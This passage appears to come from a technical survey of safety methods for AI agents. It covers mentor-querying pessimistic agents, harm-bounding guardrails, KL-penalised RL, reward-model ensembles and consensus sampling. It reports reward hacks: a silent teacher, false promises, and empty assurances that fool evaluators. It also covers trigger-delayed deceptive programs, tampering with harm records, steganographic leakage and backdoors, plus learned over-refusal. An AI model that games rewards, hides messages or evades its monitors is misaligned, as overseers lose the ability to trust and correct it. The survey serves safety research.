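5. If the drawn hypothesis has been discarded, take any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and query if there is none.

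The check works because the mentor never enters a trap. If the true hypothesis is still in the set and every hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking an action, the action must be safe. The agent only needs to identify what the mentor might do, not where the traps are. It can then choose the most rewarding of those actions, even if the mentor rarely takes it.

For this reason the agent can eventually perform far better than its mentor. If a world has no traps, a mentor who acts at random satisfies Kosoy's conditions. An agent that always queried her would do no better than chance, but an agent that follows Kosoy's algorithm still approaches the best policy.

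The check tests only whether the mentor might take an action, not how often. If she made a ruinous choice one time in a billion, which would violate Kosoy's assumption, the agent could treat that choice as safe and make it every time it looked advantageous. The imitator avoids this problem because it takes an action unaided no more often than the demonstrator would, as long as the true model is in its top set.

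With regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kosoy's bound for a horizon H is

regret < C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × H^(−1/4)

where C is a constant that the paper does not specify, |A| is the number of actions and t measures how costly a recoverable error can be. As an illustration, set C to 1 and t to 0. With 1,000 hypotheses, ten actions and a mentor who takes a best action at least one time in ten, the horizon must be about 10²⁸ steps before the bound falls below 1 per cent. With two hypotheses, two actions and a mentor who takes a best action half the time, about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps are enough. Kosoy's finite bound is therefore a real advance over a limit result, but it is too loose to say much about the early behaviour of a practical system. The designers also have to fix the horizon in advance, because the threshold and the length of the intervals depend on it.

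### Bounding the probability of harm

A worst-case estimate can also be used to veto another system's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a *guardrail*, a check that rejects any action whose probability of causing harm might exceed a limit C. The true probability is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on it.

They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote fails if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct one, but relying on it alone could let a single implausible theory block every action. They therefore take each theory's posterior weight into account.

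One of their bounds applies when observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The bound is the harm probability predicted by the theory for which the product of that probability and the theory's posterior weight is highest. After enough observations, it is at least as high as the true probability, because the true theory eventually outweighs all the others. The proof does not establish how many observations are enough. An agent's actions also affect what it observes, so its data are usually not independent.

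A stronger result allows any kind of data. It uses the same top set as the imitator, with the same threshold α. Let w be the true theory's prior weight. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the top set

Suppose theory A has a weight of 0.9 and gives an action a 1 per cent chance of harm, while theory B has a weight of 0.1 and gives it a 50 per cent chance. The weighted average is 5.9 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average with a limit of 10 per cent would allow the action. The product of weight and harm is larger for B (0.05) than for A (0.009), so the rule for independent data uses B's estimate and rejects the action. The top-set rule also rejects it if α is 0.05, but allows it if α is 0.2, because the set then excludes B.

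Like Cohen and Hutter, Bengio and colleagues consider what happens if the system learns from a record of harm that somebody could falsify. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when the record shows harm. Accurate data cannot distinguish the two theories, but if α is small enough, both will probably be in the top set until the record is first wrong. If tampering with the record counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

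### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an artificial gambling task with ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features add to the reward. The 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules all start with equal weight. Rewards also vary at random. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the most rewarding options are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes at each setting.

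For comparison, the experiment also included a guardrail that used the weighted average of all the theories and one that had access to the true rule, which would not normally be available. With a limit of 10 per cent, even the guardrail that used the true rule let many episodes end in an explosion. The limit applies to each action separately, so the risk can build up over a long series of actions. If every action carried exactly a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93 per cent.

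The top-set guardrail's behavior depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as conservative as the top-set version with a low α. On this task, taking the worst case over a top set had no clear advantage over weighted averaging.

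The guarantee was of little use at most settings. Each rule has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee of 95 per cent requires an α below about 0.00005, and any α above about 0.001 gives no guarantee. In practice, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50 per cent, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. It did well overall because of its results on less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less.

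If the guardrail rejects every option in this experiment, the episode ends, which is a form of abstention, and no mentor takes over. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's scheme, might limit the overcaution. They also ask how to correct for errors in a trained estimator, as opposed to an exactly calculated one, since the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the estimator underestimates.

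### An honest predictor

The 2024 bounds assume that somebody can calculate the posterior, which is impossible for a realistic set of theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, mainly at the research organisation LawZero, proposes training a neural network to approximate the posterior. Three of them, including Bengio and Cohen, also worked on the 2024 paper. Their predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. It could serve as a guardrail for an agent by estimating, for example, how likely an action is to cause harm.

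Their main concern is that the predictor might develop aims of its own and choose its answers to influence events. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank and so come true. Training the predictor on the results of its own published forecasts could favour forecasts that bring themselves about. The proposed training process therefore uses no feedback from the effects of deployed answers and only corrects inconsistencies among the predictor's beliefs.

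The predictor in the 2026 proposal approximates a posterior, which the 2024 paper needs for its bounds but does not explain how to obtain. This does not complete the guardrail, because the strongest bound also requires the highest estimate of harm in the top set. The 2024 paper describes finding that set as much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone. A predictor that outputs only its overall probability of harm would be closer to the averaging guardrail, which had no comparable guarantee in the experiment. The 2026 proposal argues separately, and partly formally, that the predictor is accurate and that its answers are safe. Both arguments depend on how closely the predictor approximates the posterior.

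### Implementations of pessimistic agents

With Cohen as adviser, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people new to the field, built a simplified pessimistic agent that uses no world models. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes the method. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation, called the Q-value, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The team's agent instead keeps a distribution of possible Q-values for each action and compares actions by a low percentile of their distributions, such as the fifth.

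In the contract example, the new contract has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth 0. Its fifth percentile is 0 and its twentieth is 0.9, so an agent using the fifth percentile would choose the usual contract, as with a β of 0.95, and one using the twentieth would choose the new contract, as with a β of 0.8. The two methods can differ when there are more models, because using a percentile discards the lowest values, whereas using a top set discards the least probable models.

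The team reported that its agent outperformed the mentor, avoided unsafe outcomes with high probability and eventually stopped asking for help. That supports the basic idea, but only in a finite environment, where the agent can meet the same situations repeatedly. Cohen and Hutter had already noted that a much simpler rule, taking only actions the mentor has taken in the same situation, may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. They designed their agent for worlds in which situations hardly ever repeat, which the team's experiment does not test.

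*Learning to be Cautious* (2025) uses an ensemble of neural networks to represent uncertainty about rewards. Its planning method draws N reward functions and prepares for the k worst of them. In the contract example, if N is 20 and k is 1, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one draw comes from model B, so the new contract is worth only about 0.11 on average and the agent chooses the usual one. If k is also 20, the method takes a plain average and the agent chooses the new contract. The resulting policies behaved cautiously in every task in the study, without task-specific safety settings. However, the ensemble covered uncertainty only about rewards, and if all its networks predicted the same wrong reward, the agent would have no reason to be cautious.

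Neither project shows that Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem still holds under the approximations. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests applying pessimism only to selected questions, so that the system loses less performance by guarding against unlikely dangers. For example, a system trained on examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is currently lying and use ordinary averages for everything else. But its developers would have to decide in advance which questions matter, and the original agent was meant to protect against failures that nobody had thought of.

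## Reinforcement learning held close to a reference policy

The pessimistic agents described so far need far more computation than any language model developer has, so developers use a restraint that needs less. They first train a network to predict text that people have written, which produces the *base policy*. They then use reinforcement learning to increase the network's reward, with a penalty for departing from the base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) states that all cutting-edge language models at the time were trained this way.

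The penalty is a soft fallback. The system behaves like the base policy wherever deviating would gain it little reward, but it never hands over a decision or queries anyone.

### The KL penalty

Training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy, and β sets the price of a departure. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the responses y that π gives to each prompt x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the base policy to give some response, that response loses 2.3β of its reward.

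The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses in its analysis:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward. Suppose the base policy answers a client honestly 99 per cent of the time and makes a false promise 1 per cent of the time. Clients like promises, so the false promise earns a reward of 2 and the honest answer only 1. With a β of 1, the best policy makes the false promise in 2.7 per cent of its replies. With a β of 0.2 the share is 60 per cent, and with a β of 0.1 it is 99.6 per cent. A reply that the base policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

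A *reward hack* is a response that earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. The formula implies that two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the base policy, so the penalty favours an honest answer over an equally rewarded hack only as much as the base policy already did. Actual training can do worse than the formula implies. *Wrong the Same Way* found that hacking increased when a hack worked on more prompts, and that this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

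*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with programs that check answers, points out that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees few hacks only if the base policy rarely hacks and the permitted divergence is very small. If the base policy hacks with a probability of one in a million, a divergence of 1 nat per response is enough to raise that to nearly one in ten, and 0.01 nats is enough to raise it to about one in 640.

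Other measures of distance would be worse than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 1 per cent, an agent could move 1 per cent of its probability to a disastrous action that the base policy would never take, which a finite limit on KL divergence would prevent. They proved that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the expected reward gain probability, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

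### Why closeness to an imitation is not enough

A language model's base policy is only an imitator of the demonstrator, the people whose text it learned from. Designers would ideally keep the agent close to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the demonstrator, while the agent is infinitely far from the demonstrator.

Suppose the sales representative would never send a competitor the company's price list, but her imitator sends it with a probability of 0.5 per cent. The divergence KL(representative ‖ imitator) is only 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(agent ‖ representative) is infinite because the agent sometimes sends the list and she never does.

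The problem comes from the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator on the representative's behaviour makes KL(representative ‖ imitator) small. This heavily penalises the imitator for giving too little probability to actions she takes, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to actions she would never take. In unfamiliar situations, a careful imitator should keep some probability on such actions, since its training data is too limited to rule them out. Sampled on its own, the imitator would rarely take them, but a reward-seeking agent can pick out the ones that earn high reward.

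Cohen and colleagues' main theorem measures how cheaply an agent can do this. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that averages over every computer program, with the prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length (an ideal known as Solomonoff induction). Let E be an event that happens for the first time at step t, U the function that defines the agent's total reward, and v any value below the best achievable. There is then a policy that achieves more than v and whose total KL divergence from the imitator, from step t onwards, is less than

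K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability that the Bayesian average gave to the history so far, and d is a fixed length of code. One bit is 0.69 nats. (The paper states the bound with a slightly looser constant than its proof gives.)

The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program in the imitator's set. Write a longer one that behaves identically until E happens, and then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it.
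2. The additions take at most Δ bits, the sum above, so the longer program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the original.
3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. The same holds for every program in the set. When E happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight therefore predicts the near-optimal policy.
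5. The imitator then gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it, which limits the divergence to Δ bits.

The longer programs have the same form as the deceptive models that Christiano and Cohen argued about. If such programs had a combined weight of 2^(−100), an imitator acting alone would almost never follow them. Reinforcement learning can make their behaviour nearly certain with a one-time divergence from the imitator of 100 bits, or 69 nats. Over a million later tokens (words or parts of words), this averages 0.00007 nats per token.

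Neither the demonstrator's character nor the amount of training data appears in the bound. More data can help only by including the simple events, so that the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, "step number ten to the power of a hundred" is a very late event with a very short description. An agent can also imitate the base policy until a suitable event arrives, which uses none of its KL allowance and leaves all of it for that moment.

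The theorem proves that a near-optimal policy with low KL divergence from the reference policy exists, but it does not prove that training would find it. The result is a concern only where near-maximal reward is bad, as when an agent can earn it most reliably by seizing control of its own reward signal. The theorem also does not rule out that a tight enough KL limit could work. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, enough code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but they give no figure. If d were 1,000 bits, the theorem would not apply to agents with a lifetime KL allowance below about 690 nats.

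### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model they called nearly state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the untrained Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

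Mixtral also served as the base policy. The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat, but once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and with a larger penalty it never learned anything. They therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and built the network so that it could not exceed the budget. One of the network's outputs set how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had not learned to get much reward.

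With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the rating program scored the empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty exchanges use very few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. The first few silent turns used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did not have enough budget to force silence every time, but it used nearly all of it trying and had moderate success.

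GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations and preferred the teacher with less training for reward in every pairing. Each cell in the table gives the share of comparisons won by the first teacher named, with a margin of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against untrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
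| 10 nats against untrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues also trained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total divergence budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of silent turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the lower divergence per token might suggest behaviour closer to the base policy. They advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

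With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can constantly do what the base policy does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the base policy that imitates them. But this is a guess, since nobody can calculate how likely the people behind the training data were to behave this way.

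The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem's policy is simple because it earns the maximum reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons, though it probably earns close to the maximum. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event for the agent to wait for, Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the outcome was rude rather than dangerous. The six agents that the researchers kept all learned the same task from the same opening text, so the experiment shows that a modest KL budget can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

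A commenter on a LessWrong post about Cohen and colleagues' work compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier gets wrong because of changes too small for a person to notice. In both cases an optimiser exploits a flawed measure while staying close to something normal. The commenter wondered whether it would help to require that a conversation also look normal in summary. A teacher who never speaks looks odd in any summary, even though each blank line looks normal by itself.

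### A pessimistic base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this by replacing the Bayesian average with the pessimistic imitator, which uses the minimum rule. As long as the true model is in its top set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so any agent within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. Such an agent cannot take an action that the demonstrator would never take.

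The earlier example with four models and two actions shows the difference. The average over all four models gave action B a probability of 0.215, while the pessimistic imitator, which takes the lowest probability among the top three models, gave it 0.1. Suppose model 1 is the true one, so that the demonstrator also chooses B with probability 0.1, and the agent's KL divergence from its reference policy is limited to 2 nats. Always choosing B has a divergence of 1.54 nats from the average, which is within the limit, but 2.3 nats from the demonstrator or the pessimistic imitator, which exceeds it. The pessimistic imitator also leaves less room for good behaviour. The demonstrator chooses A nine times out of ten, yet always choosing A has a divergence of 0.51 nats from the pessimistic imitator, compared with 0.11 from the demonstrator.

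If the top models disagree completely, the lowest probability they assign to each action is zero, and no behaviour fits any budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act and recommend that it then query the demonstrator, which turns the soft penalty back into a scheme with queries. Designers can set the reward for an interrupted history to zero so that the agent acts whenever its budget allows.

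Cohen and colleagues could not test the repair, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a reasonable amount of computation. Accurate conventional imitators such as Mixtral are available, but no leading language model is trained to be pessimistic in this sense. An ensemble might stand in for the top set, but they are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover every relevant explanation of the data.

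They also concede that any rule against radically inhuman behaviour could hold back a very capable system. Another LessWrong commenter thought the plan would work only until someone wanted an AI to do what its demonstrators could not. A third person replied that people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. A penalty on unfamiliar steps would block some of those good results.

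### Several reward models in place of one

The agent's reward is often the output of a neural network. People compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model usually improves the responses at first. With further training, the score keeps rising but people would like the responses less and less, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. An ensemble of reward models addresses the cause of this problem, which is errors in the reward model, whereas the KL penalty only limits how severe the problem can get.

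Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to Rₖ of k reward models:

- the mean, (1/k) × Σ Rᵢ
- the minimum, min Rᵢ
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, mean − λ × (1/k) × Σ (Rᵢ − mean)²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The following table applies them to three invented replies to a client, with three reward models and a λ of 0.5.

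| Reply | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate offer | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| False promise | 9, 9, 0 | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| Empty flattery | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean ranks the false promise above the accurate offer because two models overrate the false promise by a wide margin. The minimum and the penalty correct this, and the minimum works as long as at least one model does not overrate the reply. None of the three rules corrects for the flattery, because all the models overrate it.

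*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula, −β × log E[exp(−R/β)], where β is the weight of the KL penalty and E averages over the reward models' scores, R. The formula approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is small, so the lowest score should count for more when the KL penalty is looser. Its series expansion begins with the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The false promise scores 5.9 when β is 100, 5.0 when it is 10 and 1.1 when it is 1, while the flattery scores 8 at every β.

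Coste and colleagues tested the rules using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled the training data for ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. To imitate disagreement among people, the researchers also ran the experiments with a quarter of the labels wrong.

They first used *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, overoptimisation did not occur with the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it did occur with the mean when some labels were wrong. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent when some were wrong, compared with the average single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation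 but did not stop it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles of four or five members did clearly better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five.

### Reward models that share a pretrained base

All five members of each ensemble in that experiment started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked how much this matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each model five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. They built some ensembles from reward models with different pretraining seeds and others from reward models that differed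 only in fine-tuning.

Preference data determine only the difference between a reward model's scores for two replies to the same prompt, so one model might rate every reply to a prompt ten points higher than another does and fit the data equally well. Taking the minimum across models is meaningless when their scores can be offset like this, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls the scores towards zero.

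On held-out examples like the training data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed once a policy had been optimised against one of them. Models with different pretraining scored the policy's outputs much lower than that model did. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the outputs too, because fine-tuning on preferences had not removed what they inherited from their common base.

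Ensembles with varied pretraining did best. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, an evaluator preferred these ensembles' choices to the original policy's summaries 90 per cent of the time. The rate was 87.3 per cent for ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent for single reward models. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules, while taking the mean was usually the best or close to it.

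Ensembles whose members had varied pretraining still failed to prevent several reward hacks, because every member rewarded them and there was no disagreement to penalise. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists. Policies trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

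Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to where the ensemble members disagree. The members tend to disagree about borderline cases and to be overconfident on examples far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy away from the borderline cases and into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A model set with a fallback needs the opposite pattern, with disagreement growing as inputs become less familiar.

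The two studies are compatible, since Coste and colleagues measured success with the gold model that had produced the training labels, a cleaner target than human preference, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human data and looked for specific hacks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) adds to the doubt that fine-tuning creates much variety. A single network with three scoring layers reached a gold reward similar to that of three fully separate reward models, which suggests that fine-tuning the models separately contributed little.

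### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work finds that the KL penalty is unnecessary once the reward is made more cautious. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it, but a policy trained on a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic did better without it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where an ensemble disagrees or human ratings vary, and reports 93.6 per cent fewer hacks in GridWorld, a set of small artificial grids. This result is only weak evidence about language models.

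Other results cast doubt on the penalty as a measure of safety. Some developers periodically reset the reference, so that the penalty applies to departures from a recent version of the policy. The formula for the best policy implies that k rounds of this should lead to the same place as one round with a penalty k times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the reward model's scores were roughly alike, but that resets gave a significantly higher true reward, so the path of training evidently matters as well as the strength of the penalty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models held closer to their reference in an early stage of training, on recorded data, can hack their reward more when they later learn from new attempts.

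*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds how much true reward is lost by optimising an imperfect reward. The loss is at most a multiple of the typical gap between the true and imperfect rewards on the base policy's outputs. Averaging several reward models narrows this gap if their errors cancel out, which is why ensembles help, but it does not remove errors that all the models share.

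Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much remains. If J evaluators have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five evaluators reduces the error variance to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring of K responses can exploit the remaining error, by an amount that grows at most with the square root of log K.

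They also prove that the evaluators' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. If every evaluator overrates flattery by three points, the scores are the same as if flattery really were three points better and every evaluator were right. Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between evaluators, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

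Shared errors can also make a system too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when the language model judging answers during training doubts a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learns to refuse questions it could have answered. Using several judges did not remove the doubt when they all shared it.

Using ensemble members that different companies trained on different data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics without showing it or its evaluator the correct answers. The evaluator, which was the same model, estimated how likely each solution was to be correct, and that estimate determined the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, but with longer training it collapsed while the reward kept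 rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that the evaluator accepted, such as that its answer was "the only logical conclusion".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four evaluators: the model itself and three models from other families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators endorsed. They did not test using the minimum of the four judgements as the reward, and the training objective they describe has no KL penalty, so a more cautious design might have delayed the collapse.

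Outside evidence did work. Accuracy stayed stable when the single evaluator saw the correct answer for 10 per cent of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it saw 1 per cent. These checks resemble the random queries in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm because they happen whether or not anything seems wrong. A system that asked for help only when its evaluators disagreed would probably have asked about few of the answers that most of them endorsed.

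## Generating only what several models would have produced

The evaluators in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment judged finished solutions, and the same empty phrases fooled most of them. Some dangerous outputs would pass any such inspection. A long program can contain a planted security flaw, or an image a secret message, that neither a person nor an AI could find by examining it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that compares how likely several generative models (models that produce text, images or other content) are to produce the same output, instead of examining its content. If one model is likely to produce an output that the others would hardly ever produce, the method will probably reject it.

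The method, consensus sampling, needs no definition of harm. The designers only have to assume that a certain number of the models are safe, without knowing which ones. But they lose good outputs that only one model would have produced, because that model could be malicious.

### The algorithm

The designers choose k models, the number s that they believe to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. Each round works as follows:

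1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Divide the mean of the s lowest probabilities by the mean of all k, and accept the output with that probability.
4. If the output fails, start a new round. After R failures, abstain.

In the following example, three models write to one of the sales representative's clients, and the designers set s to 2. Replies A and B are harmless, but reply C reveals another client's contract. Models 1 and 2 never write C, while model 3 nearly always does.

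| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of all three | Mean of the two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 67% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

The sampler draws A with probability 0.3 and accepts it two times in three, so a single round returns A with probability 0.2. It returns B with probability 0.3 and never returns C. Each round therefore returns a reply with probability 0.5, and with an R of 3 the sampler abstains with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. A system that returned the reply of a randomly chosen model would return C 30 per cent of the time.

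### Why the risk stays low

The chance of drawing an output is the mean of its probabilities under the k models. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels that mean, so each round returns the output with probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of those probabilities.

That mean cannot exceed the mean over any other s models, including the s safest ones. Adding up over all the unsafe outputs, the chance that one round returns something unsafe is at most the average risk of the s safest models. With R rounds there are at most R such chances, so

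risk of the sampler ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

This holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe". An untrusted model can lower an output's chance of acceptance by giving it a low probability, but cannot raise the chance above what the safe models allow.

Suppose models 1 and 2 each write C 1 per cent of the time, and write A that much less often. When R is 3, the bound limits the sampler to returning C at most 3 per cent of the time. The actual rate is 1.7 per cent, however strongly model 3 favours C.

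The bound is loose when many rounds succeed. If Z is the chance that one round succeeds, the sampler's risk cannot exceed 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models, even with unlimited rounds. In the original example, that factor is 2. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of sampling from the same models can reduce the worst-case factor without abstaining more often.

The sampler also limits how much information the untrusted models can pass to the outside world. It behaves exactly like a procedure that draws R outputs from the safe models and then lets the other models choose one of those outputs or force an abstention. A choice among R + 1 options conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 2 bits when R is 3. But the limit applies to each prompt separately, so 34 prompts could convey up to 68 bits, enough for a 20-digit number.

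The method protects better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a trigger that an attacker plants in a model to produce harmful behaviour. With three models and an s of 2, the attacker would have to plant the same trigger in two of them. But some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models at once, and if all the models give an unsafe output a high probability, the sampler will return it.

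### Overlap and abstention

The exact probability of abstention is (1 − Z)^R. Untrusted models can lower Z, but they cannot reduce it to zero if most of the models are safe and assign similar probabilities to the same outputs.

To calculate the overlap of a group of models, take the lowest probability that any of them gives to each output and add these up. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never produce the same output have an overlap of 0. Let Δ be the largest overlap among any k − s + 1 of the safe models. If s is more than half of k,

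probability of abstention ≤ (1 − Δ/s)^R

This gives 0.55³, or 17 per cent, in the example, slightly above the true 12.5 per cent. For any given output, only k − s models fall outside the s that assign it the lowest probabilities. Any group of k − s + 1 safe models therefore has at least one member among those s, and that member's probability counts towards acceptance. With five models, four of them safe, one pair of safe models that overlap well is enough to keep abstention low.

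Long outputs make this much harder. Suppose two safe models write identically except for several independent choices, such as whether to put a comma before "and". At each choice, one model picks a given option 60 per cent of the time and the other picks it 40 per cent. The table shows their overlap and the number of rounds needed to keep abstention to 50 per cent if a third model never produces anything the two safe models would write.

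| Number of choices in the text | Overlap | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 billion |

As the text gets longer, it becomes easier to tell which model wrote it, and a typical text by one model becomes very improbable under the other. Increasing the number of rounds, R, compensates for this but also weakens the risk bound. With 8 billion rounds, the bound would guarantee nothing even if the safe models' risk were one in a billion.

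Real models may overlap more than those in this example, because a good language model tends to be consistent within a text. If both models repeated their first choice throughout, only that choice would be free, and the overlap would stay at 0.8 for a text of any length. Kalai and colleagues still call low overlap between ordinary language models a crucial limitation.

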